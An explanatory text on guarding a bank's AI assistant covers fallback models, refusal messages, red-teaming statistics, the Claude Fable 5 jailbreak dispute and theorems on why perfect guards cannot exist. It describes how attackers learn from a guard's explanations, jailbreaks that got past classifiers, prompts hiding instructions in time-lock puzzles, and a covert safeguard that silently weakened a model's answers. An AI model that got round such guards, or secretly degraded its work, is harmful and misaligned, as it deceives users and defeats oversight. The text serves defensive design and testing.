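Some failures need a new search instead of a new draft. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a system at Oracle in which several AI agents investigate computer faults and write a report. The system combines a judge model's assessments of each claim into a score between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports the report. With the default settings, it releases the report if the score is 0.80 or more. Between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites the report from the same evidence, which takes one extra call. Below 0.65, the agents use the judge's explanation to revise their plan and gather more evidence, which typically costs 10 to 100 times as much as a rewrite. The bank's system could similarly search its documents again with different words, and might find a passage that the first search missed.

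Kamelhar's system also limits the number of new investigations. If the evidence is still too weak when the system reaches that limit, it releases the report marked as "degraded". That may suit an engineer who can check the findings, but a bank's customer cannot check them, so the bank should deliver only the supported claims.

### What an explanation gives away

An explanation that helps the model or the user can also help an attacker. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents. The attackers read every message the guard sent after rejecting an action, then adapted. Without a guard, 95.0% of the attacks succeeded within five attempts.

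| Guard's message after a rejection | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, without training | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, after training against attackers | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The untrained explanations helped attackers much more than users, although the guard had instructions not to reveal how it detected attacks. Training changed the guard's decisions as well as its messages, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of wording. A second test, with a stronger guard model, kept the trained decision rules fixed and varied only the messages. Replacing the fixed text with trained explanations raised task completion from 60.1% to 86.1%, while attack success stayed at about 22%.

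The harmful explanations tended to reveal what would pass the guard's check. If the message rejecting a payment lists the evidence needed to approve the new recipient, an attacker can forge that evidence. A safer message restates what the user authorised, so that the agent can correct the payment.

By the same principle, the bank's message can offer to explain the charges on both funds, but it shouldn't reveal the draft's score, the threshold or the words that triggered the guard. Messages about unsupported claims can be more specific, because telling a customer that the fee list has no student discount does little to help an attacker.

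### Handing the request to another model

When the classifiers blocked a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic initially had Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead and notified the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal from Fable.

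Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A fallback wouldn't help with the bank's rule on investment advice, because a weaker model's recommendation would also break the rule and would probably be worse advice.

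Anthropic now chooses the fallback model by subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, blocked requests about biology and chemistry go to Opus 5, while those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. A label shows which model answered, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. After that, the original request may trigger the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

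### The hidden safeguard on Fable 5

At launch, Anthropic made an exception for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. It disclosed in the system card that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests without using a fallback or notifying the user. The blogger Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, which lists methods such as altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

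After a detection, such a safeguard changes how the model writes its reply instead of blocking it. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

Critics objected to the covert limits within hours. They thought that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and argued that it made AI safety look like an excuse for monopoly. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov objected that the model neither refused the request nor passed it to a weaker model. Users who don't know that their answer was weakened can't respond to the block by rephrasing the request,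 complaining or using another product, and they may look for the fault in their own work.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after launch, and revised the system card on 11 June. Requests on this subject would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

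Man and colleagues found that attackers learn from a guard's messages, which is consistent with Anthropic's point about probing. But when a safeguard is hidden, users can't report its mistakes, and Anthropic relies partly on such reports to narrow its classifiers. Users also couldn't check the claim that false positives were rare. Each false positive would have done more harm than a visible fallback, because it could leave the user relying on deliberately weakened work.

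Commentators disagree about whether the safeguard should exist, even now that it is visible. thezvi considers the restriction legitimate and the secrecy a serious mistake. Willison would prefer Anthropic to drop the restriction. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others.

### How an application learns of a refusal

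Developers who use Claude through its API have to detect refusals themselves, and fallback there is off by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a successful response, with HTTP code 200. The stop_reason field is set to "refusal", and other fields can give a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. Monitoring that checks only for error codes will miss refusals, and an application that ignores stop_reason may show the user a blank reply.

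Code should test stop_reason rather than the explanation, whose wording can change. The explanation in AWS's example of a cybersecurity refusal on its own service is worded differently from Anthropic's. The category and explanation may also be missing. If the refusal comes partway through a reply, the application should discard the text it has received, unless a fallback model is continuing from it.

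A developer who turns on fallback can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one. Only a refusal by a classifier triggers fallback, so if Fable 5 is overloaded, the application gets an ordinary error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the application gets the original refusal, so requests that the fallback model would normally answer can end in refusals when traffic is heavy. Anthropic recommends logging every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and raising an alert when the gap between the two counts grows. It also warns that retrying a refused request on the same model usually produces another refusal.

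Testers need these records too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, the institute's tool for evaluating models, records which model produced each answer. Without that record, a tester could credit Fable 5 with an answer that Opus wrote.

Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output if they concern biology, frontier model development or the extraction of reasoning, because it measures few false positives in those categories. It doesn't charge for such refusals when they concern cybersecurity, which suggests that false positives are more common there.

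### Passing the case to a person

Staff can approve a draft that the guard blocked by mistake, or find an answer that the search missed, but their time limits how many blocks they can review. In the retry example, 22 of every 100 requests end in a block. At 1,000 requests a day, reviewing every block would take about 18 hours if each took five minutes. One automatic retry would cut that to about 4 hours if drafts are independent, but it would also release about 13 more bad answers a day.

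Staff work faster if they see the question, the draft, the flagged claim and the source together. In this example, 8 of the 22 blocked drafts are good, so a reviewer could release them unchanged. The customer should be told when to expect a reply, especially outside working hours.

Users in distress should be able to reach a person quickly. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a scripted refusal or an automatic referral to a crisis line can feel like rejection to someone who has been confiding in a chatbot, and can leave them without support. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) points out that AI labs and product teams usually design refusals with little input from clinicians or the people who receive them. If a customer in debt mentions suicide to a bank's assistant, the assistant should give crisis contacts immediately,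 offer to connect the customer with a member of staff, and keep the conversation open.

### Choosing between the options

| Result of the checks | First step | If that fails | What to tell the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not supported | Repair the draft or generate one more, then check it again | Send only the supported claims, and offer a person if the question matters | Which point the search couldn't answer |
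| Not allowed | Send a fixed message with any general information the rules permit, or use a weaker model if the danger lies in the stronger one's abilities | Offer a person if the customer may qualify for an exception | What the service can do, but not what triggered the guard |
| Check unavailable | Hold the draft and run the check again | Withhold the draft if the rule requires a verdict | That the service has a temporary fault |

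If a check is unavailable, the application doesn't need a new draft, because nobody has found anything wrong with the existing one. When a draft is both unsupported and forbidden, the application should follow the "not allowed" row. Otherwise it might correct a wrong figure in forbidden investment advice and then send the advice.

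## Testing the controls and stating what they guarantee

Once a bank has chosen its guards, thresholds and refusal messages, it can test in stages whether they work together. The first test needs no labelled data.

### A test plan

The bank should first confirm that no reply can reach a customer without passing the guard. Cunningham and colleagues found while developing Anthropic's classifiers that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, because even a perfect classifier is useless if a configuration error bypasses it. To look for such gaps, the bank can set the guard to block any draft that contains a harmless invented word, then try to get the model to write that word on the website, in the app, in a streamed reply, in a retry, in a repaired draft and through any fallback model. If the word appears on a screen, that route skips the guard. The bank should also switch the guard off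 and check that the application withholds the drafts it is supposed to withhold. Once the service is live, the application can log an identifier for every verdict and every released reply. A released reply with no matching "pass" points to a route the tests missed.

The next step is to measure misses on drafts that people have labelled as bad. If the guard misses 100 of 1,000, the miss rate is 10%, give or take about 2 percentage points. With 10 misses in 100, the margin is about 6 points. The guard's training data must not include these drafts or close variants of them. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data. Splitting the data by attacker is safer than splitting it by message, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

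Measuring the false-block rate takes a larger sample because false blocks should be rare. If the guard blocks 20 of 20,000 acceptable drafts, the estimate is 0.1%, and the true rate probably lies between 0.06% and 0.15%. The bank should separately test borderline drafts, such as a neutral explanation of fund charges or a polite refusal to recommend a fund, because an overall rate can hide errors on them, as it can for a minority dialect.

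The bank can then run the guard in shadow mode on live traffic, with any existing controls still active. Reviewers should label every draft the guard would have blocked, plus a sample of those it would have passed. Without that sample, the bank would learn about false blocks but not about misses.

The next step is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the safeguards fail. They should attack the whole system as customers use it, because a weakness may lie in how the parts interact. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers submitted better work when they received sample questions and the criteria for judging the answers. They also warn that a team relying only on synthetic tests may build a guard that does well on those tests but on little else.

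The bank has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the policy or the threshold. If it runs the old and new versions on the same drafts, it only has to review the drafts on which they disagree. If the new version blocks 30 acceptable drafts that the old one passed, and passes 5 acceptable drafts that the old one blocked, false blocks have risen by 25. The bank also needs new attacks each time, since developers will have used the old ones to improve the guard.

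### Reading a result of zero failures

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts and none of them gets a forbidden reply. If each attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.1%, this is about 5%. A failure rate above 0.1% would therefore have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so the bank can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%. The same reasoning gives the 3/n limit for samples of delivered drafts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 forbidden replies in a million attempts.

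Attempts are rarely independent. If the 3,000 consist of 100 rewordings of each of 30 ideas, and rewordings of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, the bank has in effect made only 30 independent attempts, and the limit is nearly 10%.

The limit also applies only to attempts like those in the test. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that the model had complied with none of an outside partner's harmful cybersecurity requests made in a single message, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The same day, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute announced that his team had developed a jailbreak for questions asked in a single message "within a few hours of access", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The team extended it to some tasks with several steps after two more days of work. Both results can be true because developers are most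 likely to have trained against public techniques, and Davies's team was free to invent new ones.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. The attacker can then reuse or share whatever worked, so later attempts may have a far higher chance of success than 0.1%.

### What 1,736 hours of attacks found

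The production version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers went through one of the largest published red-teaming exercises. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that bounty participants spent 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. The participants found no universal jailbreak and one serious failure, defined as detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The failure took 30 hours to discover.

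That is about a quarter of the failure rate for the oldest system the team tested, but chance could explain much of the difference. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 serious failures on average, and would have found one or none about one time in nine. The attempts are also far from independent. They averaged 114 an hour, or one every 32 seconds, so many must have been automated or small variations on other attempts.

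The rules of the exercise also changed between systems. For the two newest, the team gave testers sample questions, replaced four of the eight test questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Better guidance should have made failures easier to find, but the lower payments may have discouraged testers from submitting attacks that worked on only six questions, so the net effect on the failure rate is unclear.

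The absence of a universal jailbreak is encouraging, but results from the previous system, a two-stage cascade of text classifiers, show that it is limited evidence. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for that system in 569,000 attempts. According to a footnote in the same paper, experts outside the bounty programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was accurate for its participants but did not extend to better-equipped attackers.

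The paper also gives two refusal rates for what looks like the same older system. Its text compares the production system's 0.05% with 0.38%, a figure from the 2025 paper on the original classifiers, but the "last generation" row of its table gives 0.073%. The 0.073% figure comes from the first week after the team deployed its own rebuild of the 2025 design. Cunningham and colleagues don't reconcile the two numbers, but different classifiers, thresholds and traffic could each explain the gap. The 0.38% figure is also imprecise because it reflects only about 19 extra refusals.

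An auditor should ask which baseline a claimed improvement uses. The production system cut refusals by 87% relative to the 0.38% baseline and by 32% relative to the 0.073% baseline. The second comparison is probably fairer because the same team built both systems and calibrated them in similar ways.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 after a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. It disclosed at launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one, and wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It said it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

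Three days later, Fable 5 was offline. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. On Friday evening, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

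The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also wrongly blocks more routine coding requests, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

Officials regarded the bypass as serious. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Other officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of discussion. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a stronger account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's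 full cyber abilities. The headline of Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* indicates that the government also feared foreign military intelligence could obtain the models.

Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic said the technique reached only into the safety margin. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, wrote in a post, "It's not a jailbreak," and described the results as capabilities that defenders need (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*).

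Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence, and it suggests that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But it doesn't show what else the technique could have gotten the model to do. Finding out would require testing the technique on tasks that only a model as strong as Mythos can do. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government's stronger claim has even less public support, and the order was still secret when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

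Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how little effort they need, and how easily others could find them. The June dispute was mainly about the first two. If the parties had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they could at least have argued about the same thing. The bounty's headline result couldn't settle the dispute, because it counted universal jailbreaks and neither Anthropic nor Sacks claimed that Amazon's finding was one.

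The new classifier's 99% figure describes one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new one. If as many as 1% of attempts got through, independently of each other, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says whatever gets through may lack the detail an attacker would need, which matters more here than the percentage.

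### Whether a perfect guard can exist

Testing cannot rule out every failure, so a regulator or customer might ask for a proof instead. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when such a proof is possible. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and require a guard to return a verdict on every prompt and draft. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden draft, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A guard can easily be sound by blocking everything, or permissive by passing everything.

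Their main theorem is that, for a model that could produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm, for every text, finishes and correctly determines whether the policy forbids it.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If such an algorithm exists, the builder can use it as the guard.

For the other direction, suppose somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain text. The guard takes a prompt and a draft, and it only has to be right about drafts the model could write in reply to that prompt. So they try every combination of prompt and random choices in order until the model produces the text. The search always ends, because the model can produce any text. They then give the guard that prompt and text, and its verdict is correct. The search and the guard together form an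 algorithm that decides the policy, so if no algorithm can decide the policy, no exact guard can exist.

A guard for an undecidable policy must also make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and turn it into an exact guard. A sound guard never passes a forbidden text, so its infinitely many errors are all false blocks.

Some policies that sound reasonable are undecidable. Suppose a coding assistant must never write a program that would delete a customer's record. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and then deletes a record, so the record is deleted only if the computation finishes. An exact guard could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do. A ban on all false statements of arithmetic is also undecidable, but a ban on listed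 phrases, or on any pattern that ordinary text-matching code can recognise, is decidable.

The deletion rule can be enforced by software that watches the program run and stops it just before it deletes a record, because this software doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of monitor can be exact if the forbidden actions have been listed and the monitor can observe and stop every action. It doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, because the monitor would have to judge the text before delivering it.

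### What the theorem leaves open

Real models stop at a maximum length, so they can't produce every text, and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. With a length limit there are finitely many possible drafts, and a table listing the right verdict for each would be an exact guard. But the table would be too large to build, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible 600-token replies. The theorem doesn't rule out a much shorter program that gives the same verdicts for a particular policy. However, Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit.

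The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error, because a guard can make infinitely many errors and still have an error rate close to zero. Suppose a finite list of texts accounts for 99.9% of what a model writes. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on the list never passes a forbidden one, and it wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of drafts. Such a list exists for any pattern of use and any percentage short of 100. The hard part in practice is labeling every text on it correctly.

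A low average doesn't protect against someone who looks for the errors. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit on the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden draft past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss such a draft causes. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of those attempts succeed and each success costs at least £1 million, the expected loss is at least £5 per use. This bound holds however well the guard does on ordinary traffic, and it also holds for decidable policies.

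The theorem assumes the policy is already defined, so it can't be applied to "no personal investment advice" until someone specifies exactly which drafts that rule covers. The theorem also isn't about persuasion. Amer and colleagues do show that a policy is undecidable if it forbids every message that would lead its reader to a harmful act, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

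### Filters that would take too long to run

An exact guard may exist and still be too slow to use. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that must finish in a reasonable time. Their results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, mainly that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut.

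Their first result is about input checks. They construct a model that solves a puzzle hidden in its prompt and follows the instructions inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't tell a harmful prompt from an innocent one. The assumption about speed is realistic, because most practical guards are smaller and faster than the model they protect.

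Ball and colleagues show that for any model there could be a second, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient output filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They point out that the result matters only where harm is hard to recognise. A card number in a draft is easy to spot whatever model wrote it, but the harm in a long business plan may depend on consequences that nobody can work out from the text.

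Ball and colleagues conclude that filters can't make a model safe without access to its internals. This goes further than their theorems, which prove that there are models on which every efficient filter fails, but not that any model now in use is one of them. They acknowledge that the models they construct behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, for example, attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed only theoretical. The results give operators good reason to distrust any claim that a filter would work on every possible model, but no estimate of how often a particular guard fails.

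### Proving something about one classifier

A proof about a single classifier is a more modest goal. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempted such a proof for each of three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each classifier turns a prompt into a long list of numbers and finally, like a probe, converts a weighted sum of them into a score. The team collected the lists for 10,000 known harmful prompts, drew a box around them, and asked whether the classifier would block every point in the box.

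The calculation is short because the lowest score is always at a corner of the box. For each number in the list, the worst case is the bottom of its range if its weight is positive and the top if its weight is negative. Suppose there are two numbers, with weights 2 and −1. If the first ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which converts to a score of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would pass that point, so the box fails.

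Every box failed for all three classifiers, even when the team used several smaller boxes. A failed box doesn't prove that a harmful prompt gets through, because the worst corner may not correspond to any real text. Kezins and colleagues therefore looked at the original prompts and found that each classifier gave some of them scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below its threshold.

These misses show that a perfect test score can mean little. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful prompts in its evaluation, but the team had used those same prompts to set its threshold, choosing the highest value that would catch them all. Even if the team had chosen the threshold in advance, zero misses in 100 would be consistent with a miss rate of about 3%, or 300 of the 10,000.

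The team also tried a weaker kind of guarantee. It fitted a statistical distribution to the harmful prompts' numbers and calculated how much of that distribution each classifier would block:

| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught in evaluation | Share of the distribution blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 80% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% |

With a lower threshold, the BERT classifier blocked essentially all of the distribution, but also 59 of the 100 harmless prompts in the evaluation. The guarantee on misses is of little use without the false-block rate.

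The classifiers rank differently in the two columns, probably because the last column depends on how well the fitted distribution describes real prompts. The method also examines only the classifier's last step, so it doesn't show where the earlier steps would place a new, disguised prompt. A prompt that lands outside the region has no guarantee. So far, formal verification can expose weaknesses in a guard, but it is not a substitute for test attacks on the whole system.

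### How to word an assurance

"The assistant never gives investment advice" is a promise that no test can support. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such requirements as a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. The bank's version might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | "Blocks investment advice" | Missed 14 of 1,000 drafts that reviewers had labelled as personal advice (95% interval 0.8% to 2.3%), and blocked 20 of 20,000 acceptable ones |
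| Population | "Tested on thousands of conversations" | Drafts in English from the bank's app in October 2026 |
| Adversary | "Resists jailbreaks" | Ten paid testers spent 20 hours each without seeing the guard's scores, and two got personal advice |

The error rate has to include false blocks as well as misses. Amer and colleagues add that wrongly blocking a draft is not automatically a safe error, since the draft might have contained a warning or remedy that someone needed.

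An assurance should also separate what the bank has proved from what it has measured and what it expects. The bank may be able to prove that its code blocks every string matching its card-number pattern, provided every reply passes through that code. The 1.4% miss rate is a measurement. Until somebody tests the guard in Welsh, the bank can only expect it to do equally well there.

In Anthropic's red-teaming, bounty participants made about 198,000 attempts and found one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions on weapons, but none that worked on all eight. This result does not cover experts with automated tools, who had already found universal jailbreaks for the previous version.

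The bank should date the assurance, list the threshold and the versions of the model, policy and guard that it covers, and name someone with the authority to suspend the service if the figures are wrong. When the threshold or any of those versions changes, the old figures no longer describe the system customers are using, so the bank has to rerun the tests before making the claim again.
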